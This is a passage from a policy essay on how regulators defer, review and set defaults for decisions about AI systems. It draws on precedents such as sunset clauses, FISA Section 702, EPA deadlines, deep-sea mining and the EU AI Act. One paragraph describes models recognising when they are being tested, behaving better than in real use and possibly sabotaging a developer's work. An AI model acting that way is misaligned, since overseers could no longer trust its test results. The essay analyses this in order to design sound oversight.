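| Judge | The laboratory; two biologists decide whether each answer would really help |
| Release | At most two of the 800 requests get useful help, and the attackers find no general method |
| Refusal | More than 40 requests get useful help, or the company fails for the third time |
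| Any other result | The company repairs the filter, explains the change and may resubmit |
| New conditions | Only if the laboratory cites evidence that was unavailable when the company made the ruling |

The numbers are illustrative, but they are consistent with each other. A filter that lets through exactly 1% of requests has about a 1.3% chance of passing the 800-request test on each attempt, and about a 4% chance of passing at least once in three attempts. A filter that lets through 0.1% has a 95% chance of passing on the first attempt. The company can meet the condition through its own work, and it knows in advance when it must give up on the filter.

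The search for tricks is the least precise row, because nobody can prove that a sixth attacker would also have failed. The biologists may also disagree. But these disputes concern particular answers and methods, and a laboratory can settle them and explain them in writing.

### Fixed tests and argued cases

The rewritten condition sets the test's size and pass mark in advance. AI safety researchers disagree about how much of a test to specify beforehand.

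The argument for setting the test in advance is that either side may otherwise change the standard after seeing the result. A nervous regulator can ask for one more study after a good result, and a company that wants to start selling can decide after a bad result that the test was flawed. A developer can also plan its work and budget around a known test, as drug companies do when they agree on a trial's design with the FDA.

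The main objection is that AI tests become less reliable over time. Once the questions are public, a developer may train its model on them, perhaps by accident, which raises the score without a matching improvement in safety. New methods of attack can also make last year's test too easy.

Anthropic's rules moved away from fixed requirements in stages. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version, in 2023, specified the safeguards required at each capability level and committed the company to pause if it could not put them in place in time. In October 2024 the company replaced its prespecified tests with a duty to make an "affirmative case" that a model was far enough from a dangerous capability. This resembles a safety case in engineering, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

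The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the reasons. Tests set in advance might miss new risks or be stricter than the danger required, and the most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. A rule requiring tests every three months had led staff to run frequent tests instead of better ones. The company had also required stronger safeguards once a model reached a certain level of ability to copy itself and survive on its own, but later concluded that this level did not require them.

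Anthropic was well placed to see these problems, but solving them this way also gave it more freedom. Under the policy, its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The policy concedes that people may disagree widely about what makes a good assessment, and suggests that outside bodies should eventually judge assessments across the industry. Without an outside judge and a standard of proof, an argued case has much the same weakness as "compelling new evidence".

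One threshold in the policy concerns AI that automates research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress reaches double its earlier rate and automation is plausibly a major cause. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if a normal year multiplied effective computing power by 9, a doubled year would multiply it by 81.

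Anthropic revised this definition in April 2026 and again in July. In the second revision, it decided that the threshold would not be crossed if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if progress would be far slower without AI, because the same balance might continue. Anthropic acknowledges in the July policy that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and nobody can observe how fast research would have gone without AI. Yet Anthropic's judgement about this vague threshold helps determine whether outside review of a risk report is compulsory. The policy requires that review only if the report covers a model past the threshold and the public version leaves out important information, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, asks for it.

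Models may also recognise when they are being tested and behave better than they would in use. The policy gives this as one reason why the company cannot guarantee its future safeguards against models that might sabotage its work. If a model does this, even 3,000 clean results do not establish an upper limit on its failure rate with real users, because the tests are no longer a fair sample of its behaviour. An unchanging test is probably easier to recognise, but the model may recognise a new one too. An argued case often relies on the same tests, so the judge would need other evidence, such as records of how the model behaved in a small trial with real users. A simple filter that only sorts requests has less scope to deceive in this way than the model behind it.

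### Fixing the question and letting the test change

A compromise is to fix the question, the judge and the standard of proof, and let the judge update the test. In the filter condition, the 1% limit, the laboratory and the 95% confidence would stay the same. The laboratory could write new requests, add methods of attack that had appeared since the ruling and drop those that were no longer informative. It would have to publish its method before seeing any results, so that it could not choose a method to get the result it wanted.

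This deals fairly well with worn-out tests. It does less to stop moving goalposts, because a laboratory can make a test harder by choosing cleverer attacks, without changing the 1% limit. The laboratory could check for this by running the new test on a filter that passed an older one. If that filter now fails badly, the laboratory should explain whether attackers have improved or its own standard has risen. If attackers have improved, the filter already in use may need to be reviewed.

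The compromise works only when people can state the question precisely, as they can for a misuse filter. No precise statement of the question has lasted so far for automated research, so an argued case may be the best available there. The ruling can still name an outside judge and require the company to state beforehand what evidence would count against its case. Under those terms, the April and July revisions would have needed someone else's consent.

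### Changes agreed in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already uses a version of this approach for medical devices that contain AI. A full application for every update to an authorised device would be slow, so the maker can include a predetermined change control plan in its original application. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan lists the changes the maker intends to make, explains how it will develop, test and introduce them, and assesses their effects. If the agency accepts the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without applying again (Ropes & Gray, *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans*, 2024). The draft guidance covered only machine learning, and the final version extended it to AI-enabled software more generally (Baumhardt, *Small Change*, 2025).

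Some software looks for signs of a stroke on brain scans. Its maker might plan to retrain it for a new type of scanner, test it on 1,000 scans it has never processed, and release the update only if it misses no more strokes than the authorised version. Each test would use new scans, but the FDA would have agreed to the question, the method and the pass mark before anyone saw a result.

The FDA settles more in advance than the compromise would, since it reviews the test method as well as the question. It also relies more on the company, which tests each update itself. This reliance is easier to accept when the device has one medical purpose and the agency has already reviewed the original version. The next version of a general chatbot, though, may be able to do things that nobody listed in a plan.

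For the misuse filter, the ruling could let the company block newly discovered tricks immediately and release a retrained filter if it passes the laboratory's test. Replacing the chatbot's underlying model or loosening the filter would need a new ruling. Loosening would need one because a filter that blocked every request would pass the 800-request test perfectly, and the company would have a strong commercial reason to relax it after release.

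## Setting review dates, sunset clauses and limits on extension

A release condition has no effect until someone checks it against the evidence, so a deferral also needs a date for that check. A review clause requires a person or body to look at a rule again by a certain date, but the rule stays in force unless those who want to end it win a vote. A sunset clause ends the rule on that date unless those who want to keep it win a vote. The whaling moratorium had a review clause, so its zero catch limits stayed in force after the 1990 deadline passed.

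Most of the evidence on sunset clauses comes from laws that create agencies or give officials powers. Officials have to stop using a surveillance power when it lapses, whereas a developer may start selling an AI system once a hold on it lapses. The evidence is therefore a better guide to how dates affect decision-makers than to whether it is safe to let a hold run out.

### The American states

Colorado passed the first state sunset law in 1976, and 36 states had some version of one by 1982, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Sunset Proposals*. Under these laws, an agency would close on a set date unless the legislature passed a law to continue it, and someone had to evaluate its work before then. *Sunset Legislation in the States* puts the usual interval at four to twelve years, with legislative staff or state auditors doing the review.

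Colorado still works this way. A state office reviews each agency before its closing date and recommends whether to continue the regulation, with or without changes. If the legislature doesn't pass a bill to continue the agency, it gets a year to wind up its business, according to the Colorado General Assembly.

Many other states gave up or weakened their sunset laws. Richard Kearney, who surveyed the states for *Public Administration Review* in 1990, found that the reviews were expensive, took up much of legislators' time and attracted heavy lobbying. Legislatures seldom closed a sizable agency, so the savings were small. The Book of the States' *Summary of Sunset Legislation* notes that one state ended its automatic six-year sunset in 1992, and its legislature must now pass a bill to close a particular agency. Another dropped its sunset law that year but kept auditing and reviewing agencies.

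Legislatures may have tired of sunset laws partly because they applied them so broadly. A board that licenses barbers, for example, changes little in six years, so a legislature learns little by reviewing it. Reviewing a deferred AI decision is probably more useful, because it concerns one open question whose answer may well change within months.

Quandt reports in *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* that sunsets work best when people believe the threat of expiry and when renewal is "an active choice, not an automatic habit". Sunsets on agencies were associated with the most consistent economic gains, though the gains varied considerably between states. Because states chose whether to adopt these laws, it is hard to separate the effect of a sunset from the effect of a legislature that already wanted less regulation.

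### Do temporary laws teach lawmakers anything?

Legal scholars disagree about whether expiry dates help lawmakers learn. In *Temporary Legislation*, Gersen (2007) studied statutes with sunset clauses, which end legal authority on a set date. He saw these statutes as useful when a problem is new and poorly understood, because lawmakers can act early and correct the law once they know more. Kysar (2011) replied that sunset clauses do not tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility.

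*The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* offers a reason why learning might not matter. In its model, renewal depends on whether certain key lawmakers can accept the permanent policy that would apply without the temporary rule. They will renew a rule that has performed badly if they dislike that policy, and can let a successful rule lapse if they are content with it.

An expiry date alone doesn't make anyone gather information, so Kysar's criticism applies fully to a deferral that has a date but no evidence plan. A deferral can avoid some of this criticism by assigning a study and setting the date for shortly after the results are due.

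### A surveillance power that finally lapsed

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets US agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad, including messages from Americans, without a court order for each target. Congress gave the power an expiry date in 2008 and set a new one at every renewal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025).

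These renewals were real decisions. Debate intensified as each expiry date approached, and Congress made most of its changes to the power through the renewal laws. The 2024 renewal banned the collection of messages that merely mention a target and required more supervision of FBI searches. It also widened the power by adding the drug trade to the subjects that agencies may investigate and requiring more kinds of company to help them. An expiry date gives everyone who wants to change a rule a chance to do so, including those who want to widen it.

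The next deadline was 20 April 2026. Congress could not agree on whether officials should need a warrant to look at Americans' messages, so it extended the deadline by ten days and then by about six weeks. Representative Chip Roy welcomed the short extensions, saying that each day without a long one kept reform possible (Washington Times, 2026). Senator Ron Wyden let the second extension pass in return for a promise that the two leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee would ask the government to publish, within 15 days, a secret court opinion that had criticised the agencies' filtering tools.

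That was a sensible condition for an extension, because it would have given new evidence to the people who had to vote. But the leaders had promised only to ask for the opinion to be published. The power expired on 12 June, and ten days later the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) found no sign that the government had published it.

The surveillance continued after the power lapsed in June, because Congress had let existing court orders run until they expired. Shortly before the lapse, the Brennan Center, a civil liberties group, complained in *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* (2026) that supporters of renewal were warning of an immediate blackout to push members into accepting a bill without reforms. As of 20 November, Congress had not renewed the power. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic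 Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reports that two senior Democrats wanted to renew it before the new Congress arrived, and that collection may continue until 17 March 2027.

A grace period like this prevents a sudden loss, but people who know that nothing will happen on the official date will treat the end of the grace period as the deadline.

### The EU's temporary rule on scanning messages

Some messaging companies scan users' messages for images of child sexual abuse. In December 2020, EU privacy rules began to cover these services, which removed the legal basis for scanning. Facebook stopped scanning, according to heise online's *Chat control*. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights* records a fall of about 58% in reports concerning EU countries, which lasted until the EU passed a temporary exception in 2021.

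The EU's interim exception to its ePrivacy rules, which let companies voluntarily scan for child sexual abuse material, was meant to last three years while the EU wrote a permanent law. In February 2024 negotiators agreed to extend it to 3 April 2026, as Agence Europe reported. The permanent law was still unfinished as that date approached. The Commission and the member governments wanted two more years on the same terms. The European Parliament wanted the exception to end in August 2027 and to narrow what companies could scan, according to Digital Watch's *EU interim ePrivacy derogation for voluntary CSAM detection expires* (2026). Talks failed on 16 March, and the exception lapsed.

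The EU's interim chat-scanning rules lapsed for almost four months. Governments adopted a new version on 23 July. Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) reports that it leaves out end-to-end encrypted apps such as WhatsApp and Signal, and CADE's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection* (2026) attributes that exclusion to amendments Parliament adopted on 9 July. The new version took effect on 31 July and runs until 3 April 2028, so a three-year measure will have lasted nearly seven years, interrupted only by that gap.

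The permanent law, which the Commission proposed in 2022, remains unsettled. On 1 December, *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026) reported that negotiators had provisionally left encrypted messages out of it. They had not agreed whether companies may look for new images and for adults grooming children, or whether a judge must approve the scanning. Their next meeting is due on 8 December.

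The Internet Watch Foundation, which works to remove abuse images, objects that a temporary rule leaves children's protection dependent on one political decision after another. The 58% fall supports that worry, although the fall is in reports, not in abuse itself. Critics cited by heise online point to German police figures in which almost half of the reports had no relevance to a criminal case. However, the time limit also helped Parliament get a narrower rule, because governments needed its consent again and could have ignored it if the exception had been permanent.

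In both histories, legislators treated a temporary rule as something to trade with. They resumed negotiations when each date approached, but they never had to reach a final decision because they could always vote for another date. An AI ruling with unlimited extensions would have the same weakness.

### An experiment with deadlines

Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir tested how deadlines affect individuals in *Choice under Conflict* (*Psychological Science*, 1992). They offered students five dollars to fill in and return a long questionnaire. One group had five days, another had three weeks, and a third had no deadline.

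| Time allowed | Share who returned the questionnaire |
|---|---|
| Five days | 60% |
| Three weeks | 42% |
| No deadline | 25% |

Fewer of the students with more time finished, although they could have done everything the five-day group did. Tversky and Shafir attributed this to people putting a task off when nothing forces them to choose, and then forgetting it or losing interest.

The experiment involved a small payment and a task that each student could finish alone. An official deciding on an AI system has to wait for testers, lawyers and colleagues, and a shorter deadline does not speed up a study that needs three months. The experiment also measured completion and did not measure the quality of the work. The bunching of FDA approvals just before deadlines suggests that haste can do harm.

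The pattern does not always hold. In a study published in 2022, Stephen Knowles and colleagues invited people to complete an online survey that would earn money for charity, giving them a week, a month or no deadline. The response was lowest with a month and highest with no deadline. They suspect that a month gave people permission to put the survey off, while people took the lack of a deadline to mean they should respond now. This does not support open-ended rulings, because "until further notice" does not suggest urgency. But in both experiments, a distant deadline worked less well than a near one.

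### California's interim zoning ordinances

A long-standing California law limits how long cities and counties can postpone a land-use decision. Section 65858 of the state's Government Code lets them ban a use of land that might conflict with zoning rules they are studying or intend to study soon. They can do this without the usual notice and hearing, but the ban lasts only 45 days.

| Step | Length | Total so far | What the council must do |
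|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt the ban | 45 days | 45 days | Find a current and immediate threat to health, safety or welfare; pass it by four-fifths |
| Extend it once | 10 months and 15 days | 1 year | Issue a written report ten days before expiry; give notice and hold a hearing; make the finding and win the vote again |
| Extend it again | 1 year | 2 years | The same again |
| After two years | None | 2 years | Adopt permanent rules or let the ban end |

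A council that gives notice and holds a hearing before it first adopts the ban may instead use one extension of 22 months and 15 days. The total is two years either way. The written report must describe what the council has done about the problem that led to the ban. When the ban expires, the council cannot adopt a new interim ban on the same property unless it is responding to different circumstances.

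The voting rule makes it easier to decide than to keep waiting. On a council of five, four members must agree to begin or extend the ban, but three can normally adopt permanent zoning. The whaling commission's three-quarters rule has the opposite effect.

The report is a weaker safeguard because the law sets no minimum for how much a council must have achieved. A council could report only two meetings and a consultant's contract and still vote for another year. Residents and landowners can at least challenge the report at the hearing.

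Councils have begun to use such powers against data centres built to train and run AI. In January 2026 Monterey Park, a city east of Los Angeles, adopted a 45-day moratorium after residents objected to a planned data centre, and began preparing a permanent ban. Councils elsewhere have started with longer periods under their own states' laws. St. Charles, Missouri, imposed a one-year moratorium in August 2025, and Madison, Wisconsin, did the same in January 2026. DeKalb County, Georgia, paused applications in summer 2025 and in December extended the pause to June 2026.

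These councils were worried about electricity, water and noise, not about what the AI would do. Unlike most AI regulators, they could also meet their release condition themselves by writing the zoning rules they were waiting for, and two years is ample time for that. An agency waiting for a reliable test of whether a model will deceive its users may find that nobody knows how to build one.

Courts also add some pressure to keep moratoria short. In a 2002 case about a 32-month building moratorium around Lake Tahoe, the US Supreme Court refused to treat every such moratorium as a taking of property that requires compensation. But it said that one lasting more than a year might deserve "special skepticism".

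### A ban that ran out

California also passed a temporary ban with none of these steps. From 1 January 2020 until 1 January 2023, state law barred police from using face recognition with body cameras. The law did not require a study or a progress report, and it did not assign any official to recommend what should come next.

In 2022 Senator Steven Bradford proposed to make the ban permanent, but the bill failed in the Senate. A 2023 bill to bring the ban back did not become law either. One can fairly call the 2022 vote a decision, since legislators could have kept the ban and did not. But they had no more evidence about the cameras than when they passed the ban, because the law had not required anyone to collect any.

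California's three-year ban also came at an awkward time. Axon, the main American maker of police body cameras, announced in 2019 that it would not sell face recognition on them for the time being. In December 2025, almost three years after the ban ended, police in Edmonton, Canada, began a small trial of Axon cameras that could match faces to a watch list. A review that began when a police force first asked to use the technology would have had something to examine.

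### Setting the clock for an AI system

The agency should base the length of the first period on the work to be done in it. Suppose a laboratory needs eight weeks to write and run its tests and two to report the results, and the agency then needs four to decide. That makes 14 weeks, so the agency might set the review date at 16. A round figure such as a year is not based on the work, and the developer may have replaced the model before the year is up.

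Very short periods can keep officials reviewing almost continuously, as a 45-day period would if each review took six weeks. California's first 45 days still make sense because the council has acted in a hurry and without hearing the other side. An agency that blocks an AI system overnight after an incident could do the same, allowing a few weeks to hold a hearing and choose a laboratory, then a longer period for the tests.

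Some reviews should start before the date because something has happened. A ruling on the health ministry's chatbot could order an early review in any of these cases:

- the developer submits evidence that it has met every release condition;
- the developer replaces the underlying model;
- a similar chatbot used elsewhere seriously harms a patient, or completes a large trial without doing so;
- the legislature passes a law on the subject.

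The ruling should name someone to watch for these events. The developer will report good news promptly, so the ministry mainly needs to watch for bad news. The ruling should set a review date in addition to these events. California's nuclear moratorium depends only on an event, which has not occurred in fifty years.

If the agency wants more time when the date arrives, it should have to report what it has learned and what remains open, explain why the work is unfinished and, above all, say what will be different in the next period. If the laboratory could not hire enough biologists, for example, the agency should say how it will now find them, because a promise to keep looking gives no good reason to expect a better result.

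Each extension should also be harder to obtain than the last. A board could approve the first by simple majority and require a four-fifths majority for the second. In a ministry where one person decides, the second could require a more senior official's signature. Shorter extensions help too, because an agency that is nearly finished should not need another full period.

Finally, the ruling needs to cap the total length of the hold. In the worked example of a system with a 24-month life, a hold longer than about 7.3 months left the public worse off than immediate release. An agency in that position could allow itself 90 days, then 90 more, then 30, for a total of 210 days, or just under seven months. After that it would have to permit or refuse the release. Both sides will be tempted to restart the count when the developer updates its model. California's rule on new circumstances suggests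 restarting it only if the new version raises a danger that the old one did not.

### Waiting out the clock

The most serious objection to an expiry date is that it lifts the protection even if the danger remains. A model does not become safer just because 210 days have gone by. Worse, a developer who knows the date may wait for it instead of making the model safer.

Suppose a developer would earn 1 million dollars a month from a system that an agency has put on hold for 12 months. Testing would take four months, cost 3 million and have an 80% chance of success. A failed test would mean refusal. Let *V* be what the developer expects to earn after the twelfth month, in millions. If it tests now and passes, it gains eight extra months of sales, so testing is worth:

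0.8 × (8 + *V*) − 3 = 3.4 + 0.8*V*

If the hold simply expires, waiting is worth *V*. Testing is the better choice only when *V* is below 17. A developer with a more valuable product does better to produce no evidence and wait for the hold to expire. The numbers are invented, but in general, the more a company stands to lose from a bad result, the more an automatic expiry rewards it for not testing.

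An expiry date also helps anyone who can block a vote. Opponents of California's body-camera ban only had to prevent a majority from voting to extend it, rather than persuade the legislature to repeal it. Under the zoning law, two members of a five-member council can end a ban by blocking its extension, even while the threat remains.

But the date can force a decision without granting permission. If the developer in the example gets nothing when the year ends without evidence, waiting is worth zero and testing is the better choice at any value of *V*. The cap then limits how long the agency may defer, and if the agency reaches it without proof of safety, it can refuse permission. The rules need a separate provision for what happens if officials miss the date.

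Keeping a hold in place until the agency rules gives up some of the pressure that a sunset clause creates. Officials have less reason to act if they know the hold will continue without a decision, and the White House office that missed its 2025 deadline on gain-of-function research faced no automatic consequence. An expiry date can still be better where the harm would be modest and reversible and the agency often leaves things undecided. A city that lets its pause on data centres lapse, for example, can still regulate the next one. But if a hold lapses on a model whose developer intends to publish it for download, the release cannot be undone, so the agency should be required to rule by the date and the hold should stay in place until it does.

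## Choosing what happens if nobody decides

Every ruling with a review date has a default if that date is missed, even if nobody wrote one down, because the next day people are either allowed to use the system or not. The drafter can set the default to allow the use, keep it prohibited, impose a harsher rule that both the regulator and the applicant want to avoid, or pass the decision to another body. Lawmakers have tried all four options outside AI, with quite different results.

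### Permission: American mergers

Large American mergers go ahead unless officials object in time. Under a 1976 law, the companies notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department and then usually wait 30 days. If neither agency asks for more information, the companies may close the deal. If one does ask, both companies must supply it and then wait another 30 days. After that, the agency can stop the merger only by persuading a court to block it.

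Congress created the waiting period because mergers are hard to undo. Before 1976 the agencies often had to sue after a deal had closed, and in one case the government took 17 years to separate two pipeline companies.

In fiscal year 2022, companies reported 3,152 deals and the agencies asked for more information about 47 of them. The default therefore settles nearly all cases without any official having to write a decision. Most of those deals were probably harmless, but when permission is the default, nothing prompts officials to explain why they thought so.

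A surge in filings strained the arrangement in 2021, and the FTC began to warn some companies that it had not finished investigating and that they would merge at their own risk. The law had always let the agencies sue after a deal closed, but a late challenge is hard to win. The FTC let Facebook buy Instagram in 2012, sued in 2020 to undo the purchase, and lost in 2025, after the market had changed a great deal.

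### Continued prohibition: new chemicals

The United States has used both of the simplest defaults for new chemicals. A company that wants to make one must notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 90 days beforehand. Until 2016, it could start production if the agency had not acted within those 90 days, and most notices arrived without any test data on toxicity. Congress reversed the default in 2016, so the company must now wait until the EPA has made a finding about the chemical's risk, however long that takes.

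The EPA has to review every chemical under the new rule, but it often misses the 90-day deadline. Manufacturers complain that safer substitutes wait for review while older and more harmful chemicals stay on sale. The only automatic consequence for the agency is that it must refund the company's fee, which is small compared with the cost of a long delay. The new default is only one cause of the backlog, much of which is explained by staffing and the more demanding review. But the default affects who is harmed when the agency is short of staff. Before 2016 a shortage mainly harmed people exposed to unexamined chemicals, whereas now it mainly harms the companies and their customers.

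### A harsher rule: hazardous waste

By 1984 Congress had lost patience with the EPA over rules for hazardous waste. The *Hazardous and Solid Waste Amendments of 1984* set at least 44 deadlines for the agency, according to a later court case cited in Mastrodimos (2023). Congress also attached what lawyers called a hammer to the rules on landfills and other land disposal sites. If the EPA missed the deadline for deciding how companies must treat a type of waste before burying it, the law would in most cases ban all land disposal of that waste.

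| Type of waste | Deadline | If the EPA missed it | What the EPA did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solvents and dioxins | November 1986 | Ban | Issued the rule on time |
| Certain liquids and chlorinated wastes | July 1987 | Ban | Issued the rule on time |
| First third of all other listed wastes | August 1988 | Landfill only at better-built sites, if no treatment was practical | On time, but for only some of the wastes |
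| Second third | June 1989 | The same | On time, but for only some of the wastes |
| Final third, and anything left over | May 1990 | Ban | Issued the rule on time |

The EPA met all five deadlines for issuing a rule. According to the list of press releases in EPA's *Resource Conservation and Recovery Act*, it announced the last rule on 8 May 1990, exactly 66 months after President Reagan signed the law. Two of the rules covered only some of the wastes they were supposed to cover, and those were the two with the milder penalty for missing the deadline.

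Other deadlines in the same law had no hammer, and the agency did worse on them. It missed a March 1985 deadline for rules on underground waste tanks, and an environmental group sued. For wastes that the EPA added to its list after 1984, the law allowed six months to set treatment standards but did not ban disposal if the agency was late. The agency fell behind and agreed to a timetable only after another lawsuit. Congress may have attached the hammer to the rules it cared about most, which would have received more attention anyway. Still, both kinds of deadline applied to the same agency under the same law, and a closer comparison is hard to find.

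The threat of a ban worked because a ban would have hurt nearly everyone who might otherwise have welcomed delay. Chemical companies would have had nowhere to put their waste, so they wanted the rules finished. EPA officials would have been blamed for the chaos. But the rush caused problems. The EPA had to give companies three more months to comply with the final rule, and in 1992 a federal appeals court struck down part of it.

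The threat can also fail. In 2011 Congress scheduled automatic spending cuts that both parties disliked, to force a committee of its own members to agree on a budget plan. The committee could not agree, and the cuts took effect in March 2013. Each party on the committee needed the other's consent and could hope the other would give way first, whereas the EPA could finish its rules by itself.

### Transfer: pesticides and crops in the EU

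In the EU, national governments vote on whether to approve a pesticide or a genetically modified crop. If they don't reach a large enough majority for or against, even on appeal, the European Commission decides. Governments deadlocked over the weedkiller glyphosate in October 2023 and again in November. The Commission then renewed its approval for ten years, with new restrictions, before the old approval expired in December.

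The same kind of transfer ended the EU's long halt in approving new genetically modified crops. After ministers failed to agree on Bt-11 maize, the decision passed to the Commission, which approved it. The WTO later found that the halt had caused undue delay.

Transferring a deadlocked decision to another body gets it decided, but it also gives the original members less reason to agree. An EU government can abstain, let the product through and tell its voters that Brussels approved it. In 2015 the Commission complained that such transfers, meant for exceptional cases, had become the normal way to authorise genetically modified food and feed.

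### An unclear default: deep-sea mining

The International Seabed Authority regulates mining of the ocean floor outside national waters. Under a 1994 agreement, a member state that sponsors a mining company can ask the Authority's Council to finish its rules for commercial mining within two years. If the Council misses that deadline and a company has applied to mine, the Council must "consider and provisionally approve" the application under whatever rules exist.

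The Pacific island state of Nauru triggered this two-year rule in June 2021 for NORI, a subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company. The period ended on 9 July 2023 without rules, and governments disagreed about what was supposed to happen next. Some read the phrase as a duty to approve, while others argued that a body told to "consider" an application must be free to refuse it. Later that month the Council declared that nobody should mine commercially until it had adopted rules. It aimed to adopt them in 2025 but missed that date too.

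NORI had not applied by July 2023, so nobody had to settle the question. In April 2025 its parent company applied instead to the United States, which has never joined the treaty that created the Authority. Mathlouthi writes in *The plume carries no flag* (2026) that the American government has begun to license commercial mining under its own law, while the Authority has yet to adopt its rules.

In July 2026 the Council again postponed the rules and extended a disputed exploration contract, according to Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal*. dpa-AFX's *Tiefseebergbau* (2026) reported that the annual session then ended without agreement. NORI and a sister company have taken the Authority to the Seabed Disputes Chamber of an international tribunal. EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind*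 (2026) describes these as the Chamber's first contentious proceedings.

Opponents of mining may feel that the ambiguity helped them, since a company unsure of approval had reason to wait. By July 2026 more than 40 governments supported a moratorium, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026). But opponents gained this time without any agreement on how to handle an application, and the company applied to another government. A clear default would not have stopped the United States from issuing licences, but the Council would at least have known in 2021 what it stood to lose by being late.

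### The EU's postponed AI duties

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that sell "high-risk" AI systems, such as testing, record-keeping and human oversight. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for systems with sensitive uses, such as hiring, education, policing and border control. They were due to start a year later for AI that is built into regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts, or serves as a safety component in them. But the technical standards that explain how to comply were late, and so were many of the national authorities that would enforce the law.

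This postponement delays only the duties, so companies can keep selling high-risk systems in the meantime. In November 2025 the Commission proposed linking the start date to the readiness of standards and other guidance. The duties would have applied six months after the Commission confirmed that these were available for the sensitive uses, and 12 months after for the products (Niestadt, 2026, *Digital Omnibus on AI*). If it never confirmed this, the duties would still have started on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for the products.

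Parliament and the member governments kept those two dates but dropped the link. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, starts the duties on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for the products.

The main reason was that companies could not plan around a date that depended on a future Commission decision. Parliament's committees chose fixed dates "to ensure predictability and legal certainty", according to the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*. In comments circulated by the Council of the EU, Ireland called fixed dates essential. Niestadt reports that CCIA Europe, which represents technology companies, asked for the exact dates the committees chose, while SME United, which represents small firms, wanted the dates to remain tied to the Commission's decision so that its members would have standards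 to follow before the duties applied.

SME United had a point, because a fixed date arrives whether or not the standards are ready. The new law addresses this only in its preamble, which says that the Commission "should ensure" that supporting measures are in place in time. But linking the start date to readiness would have made the Commission the judge of its own preparations, and could not have delayed the duties beyond the latest dates anyway. Lawmakers gave up only the chance of an earlier start, which for the sensitive uses would have required the Commission to confirm readiness before June 2027.

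The old deadline set a harsher default. If lawmakers had failed to agree by 2 August 2026, companies would have faced the duties without the standards. The EU published the new law on 24 July, nine days before the deadline. That threat forced lawmakers to act, but they postponed the duties because doing so was easier than finishing the standards. They could postpone them again in 2027.

The law also gives companies a reason to release high-risk systems before its duties take effect. A company that has lawfully put one unit of a system on the market by then may generally keep selling the same model without meeting those duties, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Each postponement therefore allows more systems to qualify for this exemption, and some may stay on sale for years.

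### How outsiders can force a decision

When officials miss a deadline and the default leaves the applicant waiting, an outsider may try to make them decide. A legal deadline is often not enough. US federal agencies have missed more than 1,400 such deadlines, according to Mastrodimos, and Bertelli and Doherty (2019) observe in *Setting the Regulatory Agenda* that agencies sometimes never issue the required rule.

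*Deadlines in Administrative Law* (Gersen and O'Connell, 2008), the best-known general study, found that rules with deadlines tended to be finished sooner, though the effect was modest. The average deadline has no automatic consequence for missing it, so the modest effect fits the EPA's record fairly well. Agencies working to a deadline were also more likely to skip the usual round of public comment, which suggests that an AI ruling should state which steps officials may not drop to save time.

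American courts can order an agency to act if it has "unreasonably delayed". A judge will do this only for a specific action that the law requires, such as an answer to an application, and not for a general failure to regulate well. Most judges then weigh six considerations from a 1984 case, *Telecommunications Research and Action Center v. FCC*, which lawyers call the TRAC factors:

- the time an agency takes must follow a "rule of reason";
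- a timetable set by Congress can show what is reasonable;
- delay is harder to excuse when human health and welfare are at stake than when the issue is economic;
- a court should consider what other work the agency would have to put off;
- it should also consider whose interests the delay harms, and how badly;
- the agency need not have acted in bad faith.

Many claims fail on the fourth factor because almost any agency can point to other urgent work. Open Casebook, a collection of free law teaching materials, describes these suits as very difficult to win unless a statute sets a specific deadline. Even in the TRAC case, where one dispute had waited almost five years, the judges told the Federal Communications Commission to propose its own date instead of setting one.

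Courts sometimes intervene when an agency delays too long. *Self-Imposed Agency Deadlines* describes a case in which a federal court in Washington called the EPA's delay "egregious" and set new deadlines after the original one had passed. The article also notes that agencies can set deadlines for themselves in regulations, which have the force of law. An outsider probably has a better chance of enforcing a review date in a regulation than one in a press release.

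People can also petition a US agency to make, change or repeal a rule. The agency must answer within a reasonable time, but it can refuse. Environmental groups petitioned the EPA in 2007 to ban chlorpyrifos, an insecticide, on food crops. They had to sue to get an answer, and in 2015 an appeals court set a deadline for it. The EPA refused the petition in 2017, ten years after it was filed. The same court rejected that refusal in 2021 and the EPA banned the insecticide on food crops, but a different appeals court threw out the ban in 2023.

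In the EU, a government, another institution or, in narrower circumstances, a company can bring an action for failure to act against an EU institution. The applicant must first call on the institution to act. If the institution does not state its position within two months, the applicant has two more months to go to court. The court can declare the failure unlawful, and the institution must then put it right, but the court does not make the decision itself or normally set a date for it.

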